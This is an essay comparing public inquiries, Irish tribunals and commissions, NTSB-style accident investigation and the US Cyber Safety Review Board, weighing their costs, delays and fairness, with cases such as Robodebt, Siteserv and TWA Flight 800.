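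Parliamentary privilege then made the false evidence harder to use. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, a commission cannot use what someone told Parliament to attack their honesty. Holmes therefore had to leave the Senate hearing out of her findings, though Greggery doubts this limited them much. In the Senate's favour, its committee was questioning officials within a month, while the royal commission had to wait for a change of government.

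### How long British inquiries take, and what they cost

Holmes had a budget of about A$30 million, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. She heard 115 witnesses over 46 days. Large British inquiries are much slower and more expensive. The Institute for Government puts the average cost of an inquiry at £8.2 million between 2005 and 2014, and £69.4 million in the following ten years. The inquiry into child sexual abuse took over seven years, and the one into the Grenfell Tower fire took seven.

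The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had cost £204 million by the end of 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026). That is more than the Bloody Sunday Inquiry cost in cash terms, but less after adjusting for inflation. Government departments had spent another £111 million on their responses by September 2025. They still had the equivalent of 111 full-time staff on this work in early 2026, according to the UK government's *UK COVID-19 Inquiry response costs for Quarter 4 25/26*, and that figure excludes the time other officials spent giving evidence.

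The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, divided the work into modules, each with its own hearings and report. The inquiry scheduled its last public hearings to end on 5 March 2026. Its *Procurement (Module 5) Report* (2026) came out in July and its *Care Sector (Module 6) Report* (2026) on 20 October. The Institute does not expect the final report before 2027.

Publishing in stages lets the government respond before the inquiry ends. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* (2026) answered the report on healthcare systems in September 2026, and the government responded to the report on vaccines in October. The drawback is that Hallett has to settle her findings on one subject before she has finished with the others, and evidence about care homes may well bear on a judgement she has already published about hospitals.

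Hearings account for only part of the delay. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry held its hearings on political decision-making from October 2023 to May 2024 and published its report on them in November 2025, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Report published in Module 2 of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*. The hearings took about eight months and the report another eighteen. The Undercover Policing Inquiry took more than five years to reach its first hearing, and the Institute blames much of that delay on disputes with the Metropolitan Police over disclosure and how to take oral evidence. Legal staff are the largest cost of most inquiries, at around a third of spending, but a review of documents needs lawyers too. Cancelling the hearings would probably save less than the totals suggest.

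Robodebt also shows that an inquiry can hold extensive hearings and still finish within a year. Holmes had advantages that Hallett lacks, above all that she was examining a single scheme rather than a pandemic. But she also started before her counsel felt ready, which a British chair who fears judicial review might not risk.

### What hearings do badly

Witnesses have good reason to protect themselves in public, because an honest admission may lead the evening news, while "I don't recall" is safe and almost impossible to disprove. The New Daily's impression of the Robodebt hearings was of "limited recollections, missing paper and inaction". Greggery accepted that memories fade over seven years, but he was very sceptical of some of the claimed memory loss. Witnesses who have already seen the documents can also rehearse a careful answer to each one.

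The audience may affect the questioners as well. Williams thinks the staging of some live-streamed questioning in the Covid and Post Office inquiries was not far from a show trial. The Robodebt livestream drew 686,161 viewers in total. Letting so many people watch is good for accountability, but they will probably remember the most dramatic exchange, which may not be the most informative.

Technical evidence is another weak point of public hearings. Robodebt was an automated system, but its central flaw could be explained aloud in a minute. If the fault had been deep in the software, hours of oral questioning would have been a poor way to find it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies release the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can scrutinise them, and that the government consider a body to audit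 such systems. Both tasks require specialists who can examine the code directly.

### Private evidence

The usual argument for private interviews is that people are more candid when their admissions will not be televised. Accident investigators protect witnesses' statements for similar reasons. Other investigations have avoided oral evidence almost entirely. The Hillsborough Independent Panel, for example, worked from documents about the deaths of football supporters at a 1989 match.

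Robodebt allows an unusually close comparison between public and private questioning. In a sealed chapter of her report, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a permanent body that normally holds its hearings in private. The anti-corruption commission took evidence from more than 40 witnesses, including all six. Its *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not.

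The deputy commissioner in charge decided against public hearings because she thought they could prejudice a later trial and unfairly harm people's reputations. She also worried that inaccurate stories might spread before she had established the facts.

Her private hearings did produce an important admission. The National Anti-Corruption Commission records that Mark Withnell, one of the two officials, said he had always known that the proposal involved averaging. It is hard to attribute this to privacy, though, because Withnell had to answer, prosecutors could not use his key admissions against him, and his questioners had Holmes's evidence to work from. Holmes had already concluded that he knew. Because those admissions were legally protected, there was also not enough usable evidence to refer either official for prosecution.

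The private investigation was more useful on Morrison. Holmes had suspected that he wanted the scheme to go ahead without new legislation, and might have kept quiet about his doubts. The deputy commissioner asked the officials, and every one who gave evidence on the point said Morrison had never told them this. She concluded that the evidence fell far short of proving dishonesty, even on the balance of probabilities. Yet she agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms of how the departments had run the scheme. So the public hearings were a sound basis for findings about the institutions, but a less reliable one for findings about what Morrison had privately suspected.

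Governments also use candour to justify keeping internal advice secret, arguing that officials write more frankly if nobody outside will read it. *AUSPUBLAW's Commissioner Holmes’ Revolution* treats Robodebt as an ideal test of this. Officials expected Cabinet confidentiality and legal privilege to protect the key papers, and their advice was still not frank. This is strong evidence that secrecy does not guarantee honest advice. It is weaker evidence about interviews after a failure, when a witness is deciding whether to admit what went wrong.

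The main objection to taking evidence in private is that it reduces public trust. The Institute for Government notes that people value inquiries for their apparent independence, and may see any attempt to make one shorter or cheaper as weakening that independence. Sceptics can read the long report that cleared Morrison, a former prime minister, but they could not watch him answer the questions. But public hearings alone do not secure trust. Ellul told the MPs that the patchy implementation of recommendations does the most to undermine inquiries for the families she works with.

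Victims can sometimes contribute without testifying at a hearing, too. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry ran a listening exercise, Every Story Matters, for people who wanted to describe their experiences without giving formal evidence. Its *Financial Report for Quarter 3* (2026) explains that these accounts feed into the investigations. Such an exercise can include far more people than could testify at hearings, but they don't get to see an official respond.

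An inquiry could also combine the two methods by interviewing most witnesses in private and then calling in public only those whose accounts conflict with the documents or with each other. Some people would be more guarded in the interview if they knew a public session might follow. But the hearings would be shorter, and counsel would know which answers to question further.

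## The case for letting the parties bring and contest the evidence

The case for a party-led procedure starts from the fact that the people accused and the people harmed often know where to look for evidence. Scott and Holmes each decided what to look for, but an outsider reading hundreds of thousands of papers may not recognise the one that matters. A manager who is about to be blamed probably will, because he remembers the meeting at which somebody overruled him. The family of a patient who died may know that a nurse kept a second set of notes.

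The parties also have a reason to search hard for evidence, and economists have modelled this incentive formally. An investigator with a deadline can stop at a plausible explanation, but someone whose career that explanation would end will keep looking for an email that contradicts it.

The same motive helps to expose weak testimony. The Mahon tribunal in Ireland investigated corrupt payments to politicians over planning decisions in Dublin. One of its main witnesses, Tom Gilmartin, had given it earlier statements, some of them to its lawyers. Owen O'Callaghan, a developer whom Gilmartin accused, wanted those statements so that his lawyer could cross-examine Gilmartin on any differences, but the tribunal refused. According to the judgment in *O'Callaghan v Mahon*, published by BAILII, the High Court declared in July 2004 that this breached O'Callaghan's right to fair procedures. The tribunal's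 lawyers could have compared the statements themselves, but lawyers who have prepared a witness and built hearings around him have less reason than the person he accuses to show that his story has changed.

Fairness is another reason to let the parties bring and contest the evidence. An inquiry's findings can ruin the people they name, who suffer most if the findings are wrong. Lord Howe made this argument on behalf of the ministers whom Scott questioned.

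### How a party-led procedure runs

The usual model is a civil claim in an English or Irish court:

1. The parties define the issues. The claimant sets out each allegation in writing, and the defendant admits it, denies it or requires proof. The court will not normally investigate anything that both sides have admitted or left out.
2. Each side discloses its documents. In England this usually includes documents that damage a party's own case, though confidential legal advice stays privileged. If one side holds something back, the other can ask the court to order disclosure.
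3. Each side chooses its own witnesses, and experts if the court allows them. The two sides exchange written statements before the trial.
4. The side that called a witness questions him first, and then the opposing lawyer cross-examines. That lawyer must put to the witness any serious accusation that he means to make against him later. The first lawyer can then ask about anything new.
5. Both lawyers argue about what the evidence proves, and the judge decides the disputed issues on the balance of probabilities. A claimant who has not proved an allegation loses on it, even if nobody has established what happened.

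Compulsory disclosure can be hard to enforce. The *Consultation Paper on Public Inquiries* by Ireland's Law Reform Commission (2003) describes one example. In June 2000 the tribunal that later became the Mahon Tribunal ordered a politician, Liam Lawlor, to disclose his financial records. He went to prison for a week in January 2001, produced some documents, and in July was fined and given another seven days in prison. He lost his last appeal that December. The tribunal had insisted on the sworn statement used in civil courts, which must also list documents the person no longer has and explain what became of them. A simple request for relevant papers would not have covered any he had thrown away.

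Irish tribunals, which sat under the same 1921 Act that Britain later repealed, were only ever partly party-led. The tribunal called every witness and its own lawyers questioned them first, then the parties' lawyers cross-examined. Ireland's experience is therefore a good guide to the effects of letting parties contest evidence, but a weaker guide to letting them gather it.

### In re Haughey

In December 1970 the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament, told its Committee of Public Accounts to find out what had happened to public money intended for relief in Northern Ireland. A senior police officer told the committee that Pádraic Haughey, brother of the politician Charles Haughey, had helped the IRA to import arms and had passed it money meant for the Red Cross. The officer refused to name his sources, saying they were confidential. Haughey made a statement but declined to answer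 questions, and the High Court sentenced him to six months in prison.

The Supreme Court allowed Haughey's appeal in *Re Haughey* (1971) because the offence carried an unlimited penalty and so required a jury. Chief Justice Ó Dálaigh also accepted that someone in Haughey's position was entitled, at least, to receive a copy of the evidence that reflected on his good name, to have his lawyer cross-examine his accusers, to give evidence in reply, and to have his lawyer address the committee in his defence.

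Haughey's rights resemble the Salmon principles, but they come from the Irish Constitution, so an ordinary statute cannot remove them. The facts of the case also support the rule. Cross-examining the officer would not have allowed anyone to question his informants, but it would have shown the committee how little he knew at first hand. The courts later applied the principle well beyond parliament. vLex's summary of *Gallagher v Revenue Commissioners (No. 2)* describes an official accused of grave misconduct who won the right to cross-examine the people who had valued some cars in his case.

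Tribunals then granted more rights than the courts had required. The Beef Tribunal, which examined the beef-processing industry in the 1990s, allowed a lawyer to every witness its findings were likely to affect, including about a dozen politicians who had only made allegations. The Law Reform Commission objected that Ó Dálaigh had distinguished Haughey from "a mere witness", and that the High Court had refused a farmers' group fuller representation at the same tribunal because nobody was accusing it of anything. The Irish Examiner's *Commission proposes changes to cut inquiry costs* quotes the Commission calling the tribunal's approach a "very extravagant measure of constitutional justice".

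The commission was probably right about the law, but a cautious chair had reason to allow more lawyers than the law required, because wrongly refusing one could delay a tribunal by months and the chair lost nothing by allowing too many. The Supreme Court upheld the Moriarty tribunal itself but ruled that it had treated Charles Haughey and his family unfairly by ordering disclosure of their bank accounts without first hearing their objections. The Irish Times' *The right to fair procedures* warned that the ruling could delay and complicate the tribunal's work.

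### What the tribunals cost

The Mahon and Moriarty tribunals both began in 1997. The Moriarty tribunal examined payments to former prime minister Charles Haughey and another politician, Michael Lowry. It delivered its final report in 2011, and the Mahon tribunal ended in 2012. The Irish Times (2026) reported in January that the government had still not finished winding up the Moriarty tribunal.

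Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (2008), examined both of them in *Tribunals of Inquiry*, along with the Morris tribunal into police misconduct in Donegal. He found that they had lasted far longer than expected. He blamed adversarial procedure, long cross-examination and legal challenges, but also broad terms of reference that kept growing, obstructive witnesses, and the tribunals' own procedural mistakes, which forced them to repeat work. It is hard to say how much time cross-examination alone added, and Lawlor would presumably have resisted giving up his bank records under any procedure.

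The auditor reported that in three completed tribunals, representing witnesses and other outside parties accounted for between 63% and 85% of the total cost. Money recovered by the state partly offset this spending. By 2008 the tax authorities had collected €41 million in connection with the Mahon and Moriarty tribunals, and the Criminal Assets Bureau had collected another €18.7 million that it traced directly or indirectly to the Mahon tribunal.

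The State usually paid these lawyers, even when they had acted for people under investigation. Moriarty awarded Lowry only a third of his costs, but Lowry successfully challenged this in the Court of Appeal. He has since received more than €2.88 million, according to The Irish Times' *Lowry accountant criticised by Moriarty tribunal gets €371,000 in legal costs* (2024). The Law Reform Commission argued that the Constitution did not require the State to pay everyone's costs, and that doing so had become common practice only after the Beef Tribunal, according to The Irish Times' *Tribunals should sit in private, Commission says*.

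This arrangement probably did as much damage as cross-examination itself. A party could expect the State to pay for another week of questions, and tribunals settled the amounts afterwards. The auditor noted that in Australia, Canada and the UK, people must apply for public funding before they take part. Ireland could have kept the right to cross-examine while limiting what it would pay for.

### The move to private commissions

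Michael McDowell, the justice minister, chose a bigger change. His *Commissions of Investigation Act 2004* created a new kind of inquiry alongside the tribunals. A commission normally takes evidence in private, and lawyers for people other than the witness may attend only if it is satisfied there is good reason. Under section 12, it must tell anyone affected the substance of the evidence they need to know about and let them comment, but it need not reveal the source. It also sends a draft report to certain people before publication. If the government later sets up a tribunal on the same subject, the Act makes the commission's evidence available to it.

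This replaces much of the contest in step 4 with written comment. McDowell later said he had wanted "short, sharp, focused inquiries into simple issues" that still needed compulsory powers.

The Law Reform Commission published its final report in May 2005, when the Act was less than a year old. It wanted to keep tribunals but give them clearer terms of reference, control their costs more firmly, and notify witnesses of potential criticism where appropriate. The Irish Times' *McDowell vows 'comprehensive' reform of tribunals* reported that the Commission also wanted parliament to think carefully about the public interest before setting one up. According to The Irish Times' *Draft Bill on public inquiries today*, it asked the government to drop the new Act's restriction on which legal costs witnesses could reclaim. McDowell promised comprehensive reform, but the auditor was making many of the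 same complaints three years later, and tribunals still sit under amended versions of the 1921 Act.

The new commissions have been cheaper, but many have not been quick. Most of the figures below come from The Irish Times' *Ireland has spent almost €600m on tribunals and investigations* (2025), and the dates for Morris come from the auditor. The figures for the Kenneally commission, which examined how state agencies failed boys abused by a basketball coach, come from The Irish Times' *‘We all struggled’* (2026).

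| Inquiry | Kind | Subject | Years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahon | Tribunal | Planning corruption | 1997–2012 | €143m–€150m |
| Moriarty | Tribunal | Payments to politicians | 1997–2011 | €83m |
| Morris | Tribunal | Police misconduct | 2002–08 | €72m |
| Nyberg | Commission | Banking collapse | Some months, reporting in 2011 | €1.2m |
| Siteserv | Commission | Sale of a company in debt to a state-owned bank | 2015–22 | €18m–€19m |
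| Farrelly | Commission | Care of a woman known as "Grace" | 2017–25 | €13.6m so far |
| Kenneally | Commission | Failures over child abuse | 2018–26 | €4.9m |

The three tribunals account for about half of what the newspaper found Ireland had spent on 27 inquiries since the late 1990s. No commission under the 2004 Act had cost more than Siteserv. The law firm McCann FitzGerald tells clients in *Navigating Public Inquiries (Part 1)* that commissions "are designed to be streamlined and cost-controlled". However, comparing their costs with those of the tribunals is too favourable to the commissions, because governments gave them narrower subjects and their published costs can leave out what public bodies pay their own lawyers. The newspaper's list gives €7.8 million for a commission on Project Eagle, a sale of property loans by the state agency NAMA. The Story's *Department of Taoiseach and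 NAMA spent €14.4 million on investigation* gives nearly double that, mainly because NAMA had paid McCann FitzGerald €6.72 million.

### Why some commissions overran

The Siteserv inquiry shows how badly a commission could go wrong. The government set up the commission in June 2015 to examine decisions at the Irish Bank Resolution Corporation (IBRC), the state-owned remains of a failed bank, including the sale of Siteserv to the businessman Denis O'Brien, on which the bank had written off €118 million. The commission was due to report by 31 December 2015, according to the Government of Ireland's *Final Report of the IBRC Commission of Investigation*, but its report on the sale arrived in July 2022, more than six years late.

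The judge in charge, Brian Cregan, blamed the law, concluding that it was "now impossible" to investigate an urgent matter quickly while meeting the courts' requirements for fair procedures (Mason Hayes & Curran, *IBRC Commission recommends reform of investigation process*). He had also struggled with anonymous sources' claims that proved untrue (The Irish Times, *Anonymous sources posed real difficulties for Siteserv inquiry*, 2023). These claims put at risk other witnesses' right to cross-examine their accusers, the same problem that had arisen in 1971, though this inquiry was held in private.

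The Currency's *Commissioning commissions* instead blames the government for giving Cregan 38 transactions to examine, and Cregan for not calling that unworkable. He spent seven years on the Siteserv affair alone, so the other 37 transactions cannot explain most of the delay, although the remit was far too wide. The Journal's *Damning criticism* gives another cause: he reportedly told the government early on that he lacked the powers he needed.

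Nyberg worked under the same Act and Constitution, and finished in months. He may have run into less trouble because his harshest criticism was of banks, regulators and the State's guarantee of the banks' debts, whereas Cregan was investigating suspicions about a particular deal and the people behind it. Holding an inquiry in private does not remove the protections in *Re Haughey*, because they depend on whether someone is accused.

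Cregan's own remedy was a permanent commission that would keep its expertise between inquiries and could finish an inquiry within two years. Irish Legal News' *Siteserv inquiry head calls for permanent commission of investigation* notes that the Law Reform Commission had dismissed that idea in 2005. A permanent commission would save the months that each new team spends learning the job, but the people it accused would still have the same rights.

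Privacy has not guaranteed a useful report either. The Farrelly commission's report ran to 2,000 pages with no executive summary, and a minister called it of "questionable usefulness", according to the Waterford News & Star's *Change to legislation on commission of investigation may be required*. The Kenneally commission served survivors better. Colin Power felt vindicated but wanted future commissions to be faster, while Kevin Keating accepted the long process because the judge had treated the survivors with empathy and omitted no detail.

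Ireland also still uses tribunals. The current one, on the Defence Forces, spent €7.7 million of its €8.26 million in 2025 on legal fees, according to the Irish Examiner's *Defence Forces Tribunal special report*. Those fees included the cost of lawyers for the chief of staff and the defence minister.

### What the parties leave out

The most obvious objection to a party-led procedure is that one party may have much more money than another. A large organisation can pay a team to search every file for material to discredit a witness, while a bereaved family may not be able to afford one lawyer. Public funding is the usual answer, and it has worked in Ireland, though it can be very expensive. Sharing lawyers reduces the cost. At a tribunal on the police shooting of John Carthy, one legal team represented all 36 officers involved. This suits people with the same interests, but a junior officer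 who wants to say that he was following orders needs his own lawyer.

A cheaper option is to put the parties' questions through counsel to the inquiry, as British inquiries do. The Law Reform Commission thought this could deal satisfactorily with anything victims' lawyers wanted to ask. It also suggested an inquiry's lawyer could play devil's advocate against the inquiry's own witnesses. That should work for most witnesses, but O'Callaghan's case shows the risk of relying on it when the inquiry depends on the witness.

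Funding the parties does not bring out facts that no party wants examined. The chair can be allowed to pursue those facts, as in Irish tribunals, but the procedure is then no longer purely party-led. Even a determined party tests evidence only when doing so helps its case. The Law Reform Commission noted that some barristers at Irish tribunals did not challenge damaging witnesses, because a failed attack would have made those witnesses look more credible.

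Settlement is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a lawsuit to replace an inquiry. The parties to a civil claim can settle whenever they like, and then disclosure stops and no judge makes findings. In England, a party that has received the other side's documents generally cannot use them outside the case unless they have been read in open court. The rules on costs also push claimants to settle, because a claimant who rejects a formal offer and then wins no more than it was worth will usually have to pay the defendant's costs from that point on. Families who care more about a public account than about compensation may therefore have to take the money. Even *Bates v Post Office*, which produced important judgments, ended in a settlement. Cross-examination inside an inquiry avoids this problem because the participants have no claim to settle and cannot end the inquiry.

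Finally, a contest between parties tends to concentrate on blame. Lawyers organise the evidence around whether their client did wrong, so nobody has much reason to study a badly designed rule that everyone followed. The auditor thought that auditors' methods would suit much of the tribunals' work, because the tribunals could not punish anyone and their main value lay in helping to improve public administration. His argument is less convincing for Mahon and Moriarty than he implied. When a politician is suspected of taking money for favours, the public wants to know whether he did, and establishing that is bound to involve blame.

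His practical suggestions are better. A tribunal could draft a statement of facts from the documents, ask the parties which facts they dispute, and hear witnesses only on those. It could also limit oral hearings to cases where someone claims that their reputation or interests are at risk. As an auditor, he naturally favours auditors' methods, but the Law Reform Commission had already noted that they worked well in an earlier parliamentary inquiry into the evasion of tax on bank deposits. The Committee of Public Accounts, the same committee that had accused Haughey, finished that inquiry quickly. The commission gave much of the credit to a report by the Comptroller and Auditor General, which had settled many of the background facts before the hearings began.

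## The case for specialist investigators who cannot punish

Ireland's auditor wanted people trained in reading records to establish the basic facts before lawyers argued about them. After a plane crash, many governments go much further and hand the whole investigation to a specialist board of engineers, pilots and other experts. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) claims in *Independence in Investigation of Transport Accidents* (2019) that these are the only investigations whose sole task is to establish what happened so that people can learn from it. A trial may eventually show which company was negligent, but an airline that flies the same model needs to know within days whether the rudder can jam.

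### Why aviation separated causes from blame

Stoop and Kahan (2005), in *Flying is the safest way to travel*, trace Britain's air accident investigators back to the Royal Flying Corps in 1915. After the Second World War, manufacturers were introducing jet engines, pressurised cabins and all-metal airframes, all of which had early faults. A defect in one aircraft was probably present in every other aircraft of that design, so the whole industry needed the findings quickly. Airlines also depended on passengers' confidence. Courts were too slow and concentrated on individual liability, so technical investigators worked alongside them and left liability to the judges.

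The United States adopted this model after a long argument over secrecy, which *Federal Accident Investigations* (Rosa, 2018) describes. In 1926 Congress told the Department of Commerce to investigate air crashes, while also making it responsible for promoting aviation. The department published a few full reports but stopped after the airlines objected. Officials then refused to give reports even to members of Congress. They said that without subpoena power they relied on pilots to volunteer information, and that pilots would not talk if their employers could read what they had said. They also feared that lawsuits would bankrupt young companies.

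This became untenable in 1931, when a crash killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach. Investigators issued several conflicting explanations, then had to retract them after finding a defect in every Fokker F-10A. They took the planes out of passenger service without telling the public why.

In 1934 Congress gave the investigators subpoena power and required them to publish a report on the probable cause of every fatal crash. In exchange, it barred anyone from using the reports as evidence in court. This dealt with the companies' fear of lawsuits, but did little for pilots who feared losing their jobs.

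Flying has since become far safer. Stoop and Kahan put worldwide deaths in 2004 at about 430, the same as in 1945, although traffic had grown 200-fold. They accept that nobody has settled how much of this improvement is due to accident investigation, since aircraft and navigation also improved greatly over the same period.

### How the NTSB investigates a crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has about 400 employees. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, they investigate about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, and another 500 on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Congress separated the Board from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could examine the regulators too, as the magazine Airways explains. The pilots' federation IFALPA (2017) quotes Congress's view that an investigating agency had to be "totally separate and independent"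 from any other. The president nominates the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them, for staggered fixed terms.

After a major accident, an NTSB investigator-in-charge takes a "go team" of specialists to the site. They secure the wreckage and send the two flight recorders to headquarters, where separate teams study the instrument data and the cockpit sound. At the site, each NTSB investigator leads a group that covers one subject, such as engines, weather or air traffic control. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* allows for more than 100 technical specialists in a large case. The investigation of TWA Flight 800, which exploded off Long Island in 1996 and killed all 230 people aboard, required over 18 groups, and investigators recovered more than 95% of the aircraft from the seabed.

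The investigators also collect information away from the site, such as flight logs, maintenance records and interviews, as the NTSB's *The Investigative Process* explains. Each group's chairman then writes a factual report, and the NTSB puts it in a public file.

The NTSB's staff analyse these facts and draft the final report. At a public meeting, the Board's five members debate the draft and vote on the probable cause and the recommendations, which nobody is obliged to follow. If a defect is urgent, the Board can issue recommendations before the final report. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Planes, Trains & Automobiles* counts this among the Board's advantages, because the same cause may lead to another accident in the meantime.

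### What the law protects

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the worldwide rules for air accident investigations in *Annex 13* (2024) to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. Under these rules, an investigation's sole objective is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the crash happened normally leads, and the countries that registered, operated and built the aircraft can take part. Since a 2016 amendment, each country has also had to set up an investigating authority independent of its aviation authorities. Investigators' independence varied a lot before then. Stoop and Kahan describe British investigators as nominally part of the government but independent in fact, while some other countries' investigators were not independent at all.

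*Title 49* of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a Board report in a civil action for damages over the accident. Litigants also cannot normally obtain the cockpit recording unless a judge examines it privately and decides that they need it for a fair trial. The judge must then limit who can hear it.

Courts have read the rule on reports more narrowly than its wording suggests. Since the 1960s they have admitted the investigators' factual reports and excluded the NTSB's conclusion about probable cause. Rosa, a Justice Department lawyer, shows that judges enforce that exclusion strictly. After a couple died in a crash in Mississippi, the plaintiffs based part of their claim on the Board's finding about an air traffic controller. They offered to remove the Board's name and keep the allegation, but the judge refused to allow it. The Board has begun to combine facts and conclusions in one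 document, which has led some courts to exclude both.

Companies therefore still have a lot to lose from an investigation. A claimant's lawyers can learn from the factual reports where to look, and the statute restricts only claims for damages, so it does not prevent a prosecution. When an EgyptAir airliner crashed in 1999, experts thought the companies involved might have to pay up to $600 million.

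People the Board criticises have less protection than witnesses at an Irish tribunal. In *Joshi v. National Transportation Safety Board*, a federal appeals court ruled that judges cannot review a finding of probable cause. Green and Pounian, in *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review*, object that victims can neither take part in the investigation nor get an independent check on its mistakes. Both work for a firm that represents crash victims, but their objection is good. A finding with no legal effect can still ruin a dead pilot's reputation, because most people who read that his decision caused a crash will blame him.

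### The party system

The NTSB cannot employ an expert on every component of every aircraft, so under its party system it invites companies, unions and agencies with relevant technical knowledge to supply people to its working groups. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, takes part automatically. After the collision over the Potomac River in January 2025, the parties included the airline, the US Army, the manufacturers of the aircraft and engines, and the unions for pilots and air traffic controllers, according to the Daily Journal.

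These experts report to the NTSB's investigators. Lawyers may not join, and each expert signs a pledge that they are there to help the safety investigation rather than to prepare for litigation. They help gather the facts and check the factual reports, but the NTSB keeps them out of the analysis. They can send the Board their own proposed findings, which it publishes.

The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process* says the US rules describe "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties", but the manufacturer and the airline know that one of them may have to pay for the crash.

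The Board's main defence is that it needs the parties' knowledge. Hall (1998), in *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*, thought the NTSB would probably need far more money and staff to finish its investigations in reasonable time without them. Norman Mineta, a former congressman who had overseen the agency, argued in Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) that every party wants to avoid blame, so each resists the others' attempts to steer the investigation. He could not recall a party withholding information.

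Boeing had done so in the investigation of TWA Flight 800. The NTSB wanted to know whether air-conditioning units close to the central fuel tank had heated it and created flammable vapour. Boeing said it had no studies on this. It did have one, but getting it released took three years, the involvement of a Senate subcommittee chairman and a freedom of information request. The company blamed poor communication between its civil and military divisions. Even if that is true, the investigators went without the study for as long as they relied on Boeing to find it.

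Mineta's argument also fails when the parties share an interest. United Airlines Flight 585, a Boeing 737, crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991 and killed 25 people. The NTSB suspected either the wind or the rudder. Boeing and United were examining the rudder system when important parts went missing for months, which the NTSB accepted as an honest mistake. The two companies later found a rudder problem on another 737 and ran their own tests before telling the NTSB. If the rudder was at fault, Boeing and United could both face claims, so the NTSB could not rely on either to expose the other.

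In Hall's favour, Boeing's own tests later showed that the 737's rudder could jam, and the company reported it. The redesign and refitting cost well over $100 million. Boeing was well placed to find the fault because it had designed the system. But Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator who had led groups of party members, told Salon that they had delayed, shaded or misstated information "all the time". So parties can be indispensable, but Herlihy's experience suggests that investigators need a way to check what parties tell them.

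### What RAND proposed

Hall asked the research organisation RAND to examine these problems. RAND released a summary in December 1999 and the full study in 2000. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the party system worked well in most circumstances, but that the conflicts of interest could jeopardise an investigation's integrity, or appear to.

They were also worried about the NTSB's staff, who worked 52 hours a week when the industry average was 42. Forty percent of the most experienced employees reported having no training at all. This makes the conflict of interest more dangerous, because an overworked investigator with outdated knowledge is less likely to notice an incomplete answer from a manufacturer's engineer.

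RAND wanted to keep the parties but reduce the Board's dependence on them. Lebow suggested drawing on NASA, the Air Force and universities, and Flight International reported that the study called the agency "insular" for not doing so already. The researchers also wanted a fuller statement of causes than the traditional "probable cause". According to Kahl's summary for an air-disaster victims' group (*The Book Shelf*, 2001), RAND also proposed letting people outside the investigation, such as claimants, ask the Board to reconsider when a lawsuit uncovered new evidence. This seems the most useful proposal, because the investigation would benefit from litigants' incentive to search for evidence without having their lawyers at the crash site.

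Lebow opposed giving victims' experts places in the working groups. She said that families do not know how planes are built, which is a weak reason because the lawyer who proposed the change wanted the families to send engineers. She also feared that lawyers would rush to sign up clients. That reason is stronger, but manufacturers also have lawsuits to prepare for, and the NTSB admits them once they sign a pledge.

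Some parties wanted a bigger role and asked to join the analysis. A commission under Mineta supported this, saying it would increase everyone's confidence. Hall refused because he thought anyone left out would become more suspicious. He was probably right, but excluding the parties from the analysis cannot make up for a study they never handed over.

Reliance on the parties was still an issue in 2007, when the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* noted that some experts were again recommending government laboratories and universities. More recently, the Arnolt Center's *Fly By* reports that the NTSB left the on-scene work to the FAA or others in roughly one in five fatal crashes. This is awkward when the FAA's own decisions may have contributed to the crash. The Board does sometimes criticise the FAA. According to Aerocorner's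 *What Is the NTSB*, it blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach in its report on the Potomac collision. But such a prominent accident is not a good guide to how the Board treats small crashes that get little attention.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The nearest equivalent in computing was the US Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, after Russian hackers entered government networks through software made by SolarWinds. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Supporters compared it to the NTSB, but it had no statutory basis and no subpoena power. Its members were senior officials and people from the technology industry, all of whom served part-time alongside other jobs.

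Its best-known report, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), nevertheless concluded bluntly that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Hackers linked to China had obtained a Microsoft signing key created in 2016 and used it to forge the digital tokens that give people access to their email. They got into the accounts of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

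It also got Microsoft to correct a public statement. In September 2023 the company had published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. Microsoft later realised that it had no evidence for that explanation, but did not correct the statement until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

Microsoft cooperated with the review, and its president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the report raised. But Microsoft had large government contracts and had just exposed officials' email to a foreign power, so it had strong reasons to cooperate. The Board could have done little if a company with less to lose had refused.

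Critics objected to the members' conflicts of interest. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, witnesses argued that a part-time board of officials and industry employees was not independent enough. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, a competitor of Microsoft, and recused herself from the Microsoft review. Recusal can deal with such an obvious conflict, but many security experts have worked for, competed with or sold to the companies they might investigate. The NTSB has the same difficulty finding independent experts, but it lets companies help only with the facts, whereas the cyber board let people from industry vote on the findings.

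The government had conflicts of interest too. Biden's order had told the Board to start with the SolarWinds attack, whose victims included the Department of Homeland Security, but the Board never investigated it. In January 2025, at the start of the Trump administration, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. By contrast, abolishing the NTSB would take an act of Congress.

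### Where the model works

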